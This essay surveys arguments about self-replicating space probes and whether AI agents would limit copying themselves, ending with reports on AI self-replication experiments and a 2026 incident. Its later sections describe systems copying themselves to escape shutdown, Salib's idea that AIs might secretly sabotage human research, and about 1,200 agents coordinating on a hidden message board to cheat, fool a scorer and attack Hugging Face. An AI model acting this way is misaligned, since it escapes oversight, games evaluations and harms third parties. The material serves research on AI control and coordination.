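Astronomers and physicists had a similar argument decades earlier about machines that could spread from star to star. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Arbib was the first to propose self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and he immediately asked what would happen if they mutated. Freitas published the first detailed engineering analysis in 1980. His probe would carry a 443-ton "seed" that would mine a distant moon, build itself into a factory and produce more probes.

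The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea of self-copying probes famous in 1980 by using it to argue that there are no other intelligent civilisations in our galaxy. A civilisation would have to pay for only a few probes, enough for at least one to copy itself at another star. The rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species," according to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Tipler estimated that the probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. Since we see no probes here, he concluded that nobody had ever sent any.

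Tipler assumed that advanced civilisations would want to send probes, and some of the motives he imagined were very human. He suggested that a probe could attract attention by building a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across. But the argument holds even if few civilisations build probes. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) multiplied estimates of how many societies have arisen, what share of them would send probes, how often they would send them, and how far the probes would get. He estimated that there would be between 100 and 100 billion probes in our solar system today. The range is wide because the inputs are guesses, but even the lowest figure is hard to reconcile with having found none.

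Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. In Wiley's account of their argument, a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world or to reproduce until they had converted all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* adds that, on this view, the probes would endanger any other species they met. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) mentions about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which requires each generation to be only slightly more than twice as large as the last.

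Sagan and Newman, like Salib, expect a clever builder to refrain because it foresees that its descendants may stop sharing its goals. This is a weak explanation of why we see no probes, because every builder would have to refrain. The space engineer Alex Ellery makes this objection in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) and adds that people are already developing self-replicating machines. The argument is more convincing as advice to a single builder. In the example where each copy yields 6 and takes 1 to make, copying is worthwhile only if the chance of drift multiplied by the loss is less than 5. If the builder would lose 5 trillion to a runaway lineage, the chance has to be below one in a trillion per copy. Whether refraining is wise therefore depends on how reliable copying can be.

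### How often copying would go wrong

Wiley thinks one of the best answers to Sagan and Newman is in Tipler's paper, which they were attacking. Tipler conceded that probes might mutate, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from working. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough, which is a number calculated from a file that almost any accidental change to the file would alter. A new probe could compare its checksum with the original and not start if they differed. Wiley notes that computers already refresh every bit of their memory thousands of times a second with hardly any undetected errors.

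He also compares the probes to cells. Sending one probe to each star would take roughly 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Wiley argues that even without help from engineers, the risk of a "cancer" among the probes should be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer.

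This comparison assumes that building a probe is as reliable as dividing a cell, although a probe must construct mines, factories and engines from whatever it finds. It also leaves out the size of the loss, since a runaway lineage of probes could spread to every star within reach, while a tumour dies with the patient. Wiley's point about engineering is stronger, at least for software, because an agent can make accidental copying errors extremely rare with little effort. But error checking doesn't help with copies that change their goals through learning, because a checksum can detect that a file has changed but not whether the change was for the worse.

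Wiley also accuses the critics of "biological bias," the belief that computers cannot match the intellectual power or richness of human minds. People may accept for the sake of argument that a probe is intelligent, but then imagine it behaving like a mindless cancer cell. He argues that a brilliant probe would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. As a test, he proposes that if we cannot imagine brilliant and wise humans spreading through the galaxy like a cancer, we should not expect such probes to do so.

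The charge is fair against anyone who assumes machines must be stupid, but Wiley's test makes human wisdom the standard for machines. Under the orthogonality thesis, a probe could be brilliant without being wise. Intelligence would help a healthy probe recognise a mutant, but it would also help the mutant, which would have reasons to protect its new goal and hide the change. Brilliant people also drift away from those who sent them. Britain's American colonies, for example, went to war with Britain despite keeping much of its language and law.

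Wiley discusses Chyba and Hand's suggestion that some mutant probes would evolve to prey on other probes and slow the expansion, as parasites harmed their hosts in Tierra. He answers that the original probes would be moving outwards at top speed in all directions, so predators that started later could not catch them all. A builder should therefore not rely on evolved predators to contain the damage from its mistakes.

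### Errors that build up

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that probes would spread for a while and then break down. He compares them to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein, so a faulty ribosome may build faultier ones. Below a certain level of accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate stabilises, as it does in living cells.

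A probe's machine tools would face the same problem, because slightly inaccurate tools would build slightly worse tools. In Kowald's simple model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, so the condition of generation *n* is

*S*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ,

and the time it takes to build the next generation is

*T*(*n*) = 425 / (*S*(*n*) − 0.1) years.

If each generation of probes travels five light years at 1% of the speed of light, the first generation takes 500 years and the fortieth takes about 15,000. After the forty-fifth, the probes are in too poor condition to reproduce. The expansion covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years, takes another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never gets beyond 225. Kowald chose these figures for illustration, since nobody knows how real probes would deteriorate.

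Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle make the probes accurate enough to avoid this, but he argues that they would not want to. Quality checks take time and equipment, so the design that reproduces fastest would be somewhat inaccurate. Its builders would tolerate the errors because they would be dead long before the distant probes reported back. Even with perfect copying, a probe would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and he takes a few thousand years as an upper estimate of how long intelligent aliens live.

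This reason for limited copying depends on mortality, so it is a poor guide to an agent that expects to run indefinitely. An agent that wanted digits of pi in a billion years' time would spend an extra century on better machine tools. Kowald's limit applies even less to programs that copy themselves between existing computers, since they don't have to manufacture anything.

### Limits built into the copies

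An agent that worried about its copies could restrict them in advance. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases one such limit on human cells. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times because their telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes, get shorter with each division. A machine could carry a similar counter and lose the ability to reproduce when the counter reached zero.

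The counter's limit would matter a great deal. If the number of probes doubled each generation, 37 generations would be enough to put one at each of 100 billion stars. A limit of 50 generations, taken from human cells, would allow more than 10,000 probes for every star.

Cancer cells escape the limit on cell division by producing an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which resets the count. Ellery concludes that counters in machines would be vulnerable to similar runaway replication. Selection makes this worse, because if an error disables one counter in a billion, that machine's lineage will still be reproducing after all the others have stopped. The editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes an extra safeguard that would corrupt a machine's memory once it reached the limit, and concludes that researchers still have to explore further layers of protection.

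Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, propose several other restrictions for self-replicating machines on the Moon. People could withhold materials the machines needed. Developers could prevent the machines from learning or communicating with one another, and use codes that detect and correct errors in their stored instructions. Ellery points out that withholding supplies would not work on an interstellar probe, which could be light years from anyone who wanted to stop it.

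In his 2025 paper, Ellery argues that error correction and a limit on generations address both the mutation that Sagan and Newman feared and Kowald's error catastrophe. These measures are not enough to answer Kowald, because the errors he describes arise in the machinery even if the stored instructions do not change. Precise measurement and calibration, which Ellery also mentions, address this problem more directly.

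Such restrictions could lead an agent to make more copies, because an agent that can control its copies has less reason to limit their number. In the first copying example, suppose the agent could prevent drift completely by making copies that were unable to learn, but that these did only 70% as much useful work. It would then make 69 of them instead of 19 ordinary ones, and its expected gain would rise from about 205 to 228.

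Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, nevertheless expects a strategic AI to expand slowly and under control, because it would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk. He imagines probes at about 10,000 nearby stars, each producing two or three more, until there are between a million and a billion after a few million years. The civilisation that launched them would keep the ability to shut each one down, though the order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away. Ivliev calls this bounded growth, but 10,000 probes that doubled in number each generation would pass a billion after 17 generations, so an agent that was cautious at every step could still fill much of the space within its reach.

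### What AI systems have done

Computer programs are easy to copy, but an AI system has a harder time setting up a working duplicate of itself without help. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems, each built around a different language model. A trial counted as a success only if the system produced a separate, running copy that could do everything the original could. When the researchers told the systems to replicate, eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. Larger models tended to succeed more often. A model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) succeeded in 10% of trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

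OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously reported that their own models could complete only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues tested the complete task, mainly on models whose weights anyone could download, because a system that relies on a model on a company's server cannot copy that model. The models dated from 2024 and January 2025, so the results are better read as a minimum for what later models could do. The researchers had also given the systems access to the destination computer, so the experiment does not show how well the systems could have spread across defended computers.

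Some systems also copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. In another, the researchers told the system to avoid termination, so its successes there are weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted. The experiment with security flaws that Müller and colleagues cited is evidence of ability more than inclination.

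We would expect an agent that wants insurance against shutdown to copy itself, and one copy would be enough. An agent imitating a fugitive AI from a story would also copy itself to escape shutdown. Neither the experiment nor Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, whose agents had no task, distinguishes between these explanations.

A test of restraint would have to give an agent a reason to stop copying itself. Researchers could set up an isolated network with plenty of idle computers and a job that each extra copy speeds up by less than the one before. They could charge the agent for each copy, change the instructions of some copies so that they worked against it, and tell it the rate at which this happened. With the figures from the first example, an agent that weighed the benefit of each copy against the charge and the risk would make 19 copies when the rate was 1% and 10 when it was 2%. An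 agent with an urge to copy itself would fill the network in both cases.

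## Whether restraint can last among many competing agents

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 agents are careful and stop at 19 copies each, while the last one doubles its numbers every day. The careful agents and their copies total 19,980. The doubling agent and its copies outnumber them on the fifteenth day if they can find enough computers. A smaller advantage, like the 5% advantage of the agents that were awkward to switch off, would have the same effect more slowly. The careful majority can prevent this only by keeping the doubling agent away from the computers, so the outcome depends largely on whether anyone can enforce ownership of the resources that copies need.

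### Why the front belongs to the fastest

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how colonists would spread from star to star if nobody could enforce restraint. Sagan and Newman had expected such colonists to be peaceful and slow to expand, because aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before getting far. Hanson thought this view relied on astronomers' intuitions about society, so he used an economic model instead.

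In the model, colonists travel as "seeds" between "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, and the colony later launches seeds of its own, most of which perish on the way. An empty oasis goes to whoever lands first, since it is hard to enforce a claim against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. If a colony has resources *R* to spend on seeds, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds have to set out for one to arrive, then the colony can found on average

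*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. A colony that waits longer has more to spend, and one that aims further loses more seeds.

If each colony at the front founds three others, some could launch earlier or aim further, found only two, and still grow in number while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new front until others overtook them in the same way. The process stops when *G* has fallen to 1, because colonists who went any faster would die out. The front therefore consists of colonists moving at the highest average speed they can sustain.

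The colonists' average speed of expansion includes the time they spend at each oasis. In a simple example, nearly all colonists prefer to stay at each oasis for 1,000 years before launching seeds, while a few stay for only 900. Each flight covers 10 light years and takes 100 years. After 1.1 million years, the patient colonists have spread 10,000 light years and the hasty ones 11,000. The hasty ones own everything in the outermost 1,000 light years, even though they were rare at the start.

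Hanson also predicts that colonists at the front would devote many of their resources to making tough seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed that could travel twice as far at the same risk would survive it one time in a million. A million tough seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones. Far behind the front, he expects very few colonists, all hurrying to catch up. A region that the wave passed long ago could look empty and still contain enormous unused resources, as our own surroundings do. This makes the theory hard to test, since a region nobody had visited would look much the same. But Hanson also expects the wave to have used up the resources that support the fastest growth, and astronomers could in principle notice that these were missing.

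### Collusion and sooners

The programmer Hal Finney doubted that intelligent beings would start such a race on purpose. He suggested that if they saw the danger, the agency that sent out the first colonists could lock certain principles into its daughter colonies, and that evolution might matter much less among engineered systems than among living things. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, quotes this suggestion and answers that the difficulty has nothing to do with intelligence or foresight. Companies that agree to keep prices high all benefit, but each can gain by secretly selling more at a lower price. Although the companies are clever and rich, prices usually fall because the companies cannot bind themselves to the agreement.

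Hanson accepts that a single colonising agency could allocate the oases and take its time. But "sooners", named after the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before its official opening, would have left for the next oasis by the time the colonial police reached the last one.

Finney's proposal would help against goal drift within one family of colonies, but it would do nothing about families launched by others. If 20 independent powers each had a 90% chance of keeping all their own colonies restrained, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be only 12%.

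Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) asks when it would become too late to coordinate. At first the region around Earth would still be growing and inventing quickly, so it could send richer and more advanced ships after anyone who broke the rules. Suppose the rule-breakers average half the speed of light, including stops, and the authorities leave 1,000 years later and average 60%. The authorities would catch up after 5,000 years. If technology has levelled off and they average only 51%, the chase would take 50,000 years, and if both sides move at the same speed, they would never catch up. Once enough colonists with sufficiently varied behaviour had got away, the centre could no longer influence them with threats and rewards.

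Hanson claims only that this forecast has at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. The forecast also assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself against invaders using few resources. If so, patient colonists could keep the oases they had, even though they would lose the race for new ones.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that societies that were no longer biological would lose the biological urge to expand. In *Biting Evolution Bullets* (2008), Hanson replies that selection does not need DNA, violence or large amounts of resources, as the RNA that evolved in Spiegelman's test tubes also suggests. Ćirković also argued that large colonising forces would tempt governments into totalitarianism. Hanson thinks the reverse, because stopping expansion everywhere would take a very strong and long-lasting central government.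 He writes that restraint might be worth the risk of such a government, but he is far from sure.

### A single power

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers people who have moved their minds into computers and can copy themselves. Some still spend time on friendship, music and sport, while others give up everything that does not help them work and multiply. If the number of copies of one person doubled every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion after a year. In that time, a ship travelling at the speed of light would cover less than a quarter of the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. No economy could grow as fast as the population, so without limits on copying, average income would fall until people could barely afford to make another copy.

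Bostrom thinks we could not prevent ruthlessly efficient people from appearing, because people change as they learn and add new abilities, and some people alive today would happily make as many copies of themselves as they could. He proposes changing the incentives instead, for example by taxing such people and subsidising everyone else. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would continue between countries.

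Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It might interfere very little in most people's lives. For colonies out of its reach, Bostrom suggests, much as Finney does, that every coloniser would have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its offspring must have the same desire.

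He adds that the checks on offspring should become stricter as technology improves. How much stricter they need to be depends on how fast the colonies multiply. If their number doubles each generation and each new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, we should expect the first defector after about 20 generations. Halving that chance each generation would only keep the expected number of new defectors in each generation constant. If the chance started at 1% and fell by three-quarters each generation, the expected total number of defectors would stay below 0.02 however long the expansion lasted.

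A war among independent powers might also produce a singleton. Human alliances shift, but Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove they had permanently committed to one side. Agents who cared about music and friendship could then bargain for protection while their support was still valuable, and the winners would be unable to betray them later. He thinks reaching a singleton this way would be risky and involve heavy losses.

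Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he does not claim to know that competition would eliminate what we value. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent, oppressive global regime. The word "only" may also be too strong. Bostrom distinguishes between agents that die out and agents that hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. If defence takes few resources, several independent powers could protect their own careful agents indefinitely, and restraint would survive in a shrinking minority. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the other agents would have used up so much.

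### Racing first and stopping later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that values something other than expansion need not fall far behind one that values only expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost the same speed and pursue their goal afterwards. Their probes need extra instructions for what to do after the race, but any probe already has to carry an enormous amount of information. Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow them by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck would affect the race far more than that gap.

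Because the universe is expanding, we could only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light years. Selection therefore has limited time to work, whereas in an endless universe even this handicap would eventually be decisive. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep up in this way, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

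His argument is a good reply to the fear that competition must destroy every goal except expansion. It gives much less support to the hope that agents would limit their copying, because the Eudaimonians survive by copying themselves almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. An observer who saw only how fast they spread could not tell them apart. Reasons for restraint that would convince an agent on its own would therefore carry less weight while others were still taking unclaimed territory.

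Other critics doubt that the race would be so wasteful or so long. Hanson's title suggests that colonists would burn most of the universe's resources, but one critic points out that Hanson never estimates the share in his papers, and that it could be less than a millionth. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light also takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens a journey of 1,000 light years by only nine years, although nine years could still decide who arrived first. And if a probe could reach any star in the galaxy in one or two flights, there would be too few generations within the galaxy for selection to have much effect. Hanson assumes in his 2008 chapter that long journeys need many stops, and nobody can yet settle which engineering assumption is right.

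### Rivals who like the race

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, complains that people often confuse races that are bad for everyone in them with races that suit one of the competitors.

Suppose two agents each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its own half to burn in the race, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best to burn half of what it has. Each then finishes with 0.75 galaxies, a quarter of the first and half of the second. If they had agreed to share the second galaxy instead of racing, each would have finished with 1.0, so both would prefer a treaty if they could trust it.

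Now suppose that one of them is a Locust and burns everything. The other does best to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. It finishes with 0.59, and the Locust takes 71% of the second galaxy. A treaty to save resources would not benefit the Locust, because the Locust has no use for saved resources.

Shulman's argument is an instance of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. A decent agent may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and it may have fragile humans to protect. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can also skip the work of ensuring that they do.

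An audience member objected that competition can reward goodness, as when companies compete to give customers what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, and the Locusts might have the money. But he accepted that he had chosen the Locusts as the rival to suit the problem. Real competition might never produce anything with exactly their values, although agents that come to want power or growth for its own sake would be a step in that direction. A reader of the transcript thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches a place first can defend it with few resources, in which case even real Locusts could take only what nobody else had claimed.

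Carlsmith is optimistic that agreements could prevent many of the wasteful races. He sees no remedy for Locusts except preventing anyone from creating them or letting them grow, and he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention. He finds this idea frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The power to suppress dangerous competitors could also be used to suppress new ideas, or could end up in the hands of a tyrant. He thinks completely unrestrained competition is dangerous enough to justify accepting some of that risk.

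### Reading the other side's code

Even AIs that would each prefer to hold back might race because they feared one another, as companies and countries do now. Salib argues that AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might show each other their code, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. An AI facing an exact copy of itself could also guess what the copy would do. Finally, a pause by humans would require dozens of laboratories to agree, whereas the first AIs able to improve themselves would be few, perhaps only one.

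How much this would help depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two agents would get 3 each if both stopped copying themselves and 1 each if both carried on, while an agent that stopped alone would get nothing. If carrying on alone brings 4, it is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it brings only 2, perhaps because extra copies are dangerous to their maker, an agent should stop whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop too. Salib suggests that AI development may be more like this second case, in which reassurance is enough to get both sides to stop.

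Inspection could sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could run a program that stops copying only if the other agent's program is identical to its own. Two such programs would both stop, and neither agent could gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then keep copying.

Salib notes that the agents would have to understand the code they were shown, which may be difficult when a system's goals are encoded in its learned parameters. An agent would also need proof that the program it had inspected was the one running. Even after inspection identified a Locust, the other agents would still have to keep it away from resources.

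Salib also admits that cooperation could break down as people built more AIs. He suggests that the first few AIs might prevent this by secretly sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. AIs that did this would have solved their coordination problem by stopping humans from deciding whether to build more AIs, so their restraint towards one another would not guarantee restraint towards us.

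### Firms, states and families

People who share an aim are often rivals too, because each also has aims of their own. Two employees may both want the company to do well but compete for the same promotion, and even siblings quarrel over an inheritance. States also have no common authority that can reliably enforce their agreements. Copies of an agent with one shared goal would have nothing comparable to quarrel over, and one copy would give up its computer to another that could use it better.

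Copies would still be rivals if each wanted to do the work itself, and distance could also bring them into conflict. Hanson notes in a 2008 chapter that talking to neighbours will always be easier than talking to distant stars. He therefore expects minds in the far future to have local beliefs, goals and plans that conflict with those of distant minds, and to need something like persuasion and deals.

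Even perfect harmony among copies would not make them restrained. A team that wastes no effort on infighting could expand faster than one that does, and Hanson suggests that an intense race might favour extreme cooperation within groups of colonists. Lineages would then compete with each other while staying peaceful internally. No army has ever been made up of copies of one person, so human history is a poor guide to how peaceful a lineage could be.

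### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents had the chance to ignore each other, compete or cooperate. OpenAI was giving each agent a cybersecurity test in a separate environment. The hacking of Hugging Face that Boudry's readers brought up resulted from that test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the research nonprofit METR, examines what the agents did and why. One of the three investigators came from Redwood Research.

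According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, it began when one agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and found a way to leave messages for others on an internal system. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board, and eventually about 1,200 did. They soon discovered how to get the answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject these answers, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly for this reason.

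The agents organised themselves much as people do. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared tools and broke large problems into smaller jobs. While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated further. It had inherited this role from the agent that started the board. That agent was running out of its computing budget, so it passed its work to this successor, which had the same task and a larger budget.

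Some agents also gave up their own chances for the group by deliberately ending their runs so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the group recruited agents that were near the end of their runs or had already seen forbidden answers. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score could have reached the same conclusion. It is harder to explain in this way why some agents risked failing their own tasks to help. One wrote that it should obey the collective, tried to delay,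 and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

The episode is good evidence that copies of a model can cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. They coordinated through messages and did not need to read each other's code. But they had little reason to be rivals. One agent's success did not lower another's score, and a discovery about the scorer was just as useful to its finder after hundreds of others had read it. We would learn more about rivalry from a test that only the best ten of every hundred agents could pass. If the agents still shared what they knew, a common goal or a strong habit of teamwork would be a much better explanation than self-interest.

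The agents were also unusually alike. A single internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 5%, so the case shows little about how AIs from competing companies would treat each other. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to multiply either, because OpenAI had started the runs for its test.

The investigators could learn little about the deeper causes of the agents' teamwork. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to one week of activity. The investigators relied on AI to read the transcripts, and METR's chief scientist called the analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions to see whether the agents shared a goal, were trading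 favours or had picked up teamwork from human writing.

About 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, though not necessarily because they objected to it. At least one called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, but the attack continued. A commenter there pointed to a different agent, which had discovered the login details and started the attack, and later vetoed a plan to trick people. Its objection seems to have had more influence, perhaps because the others were building on its work.
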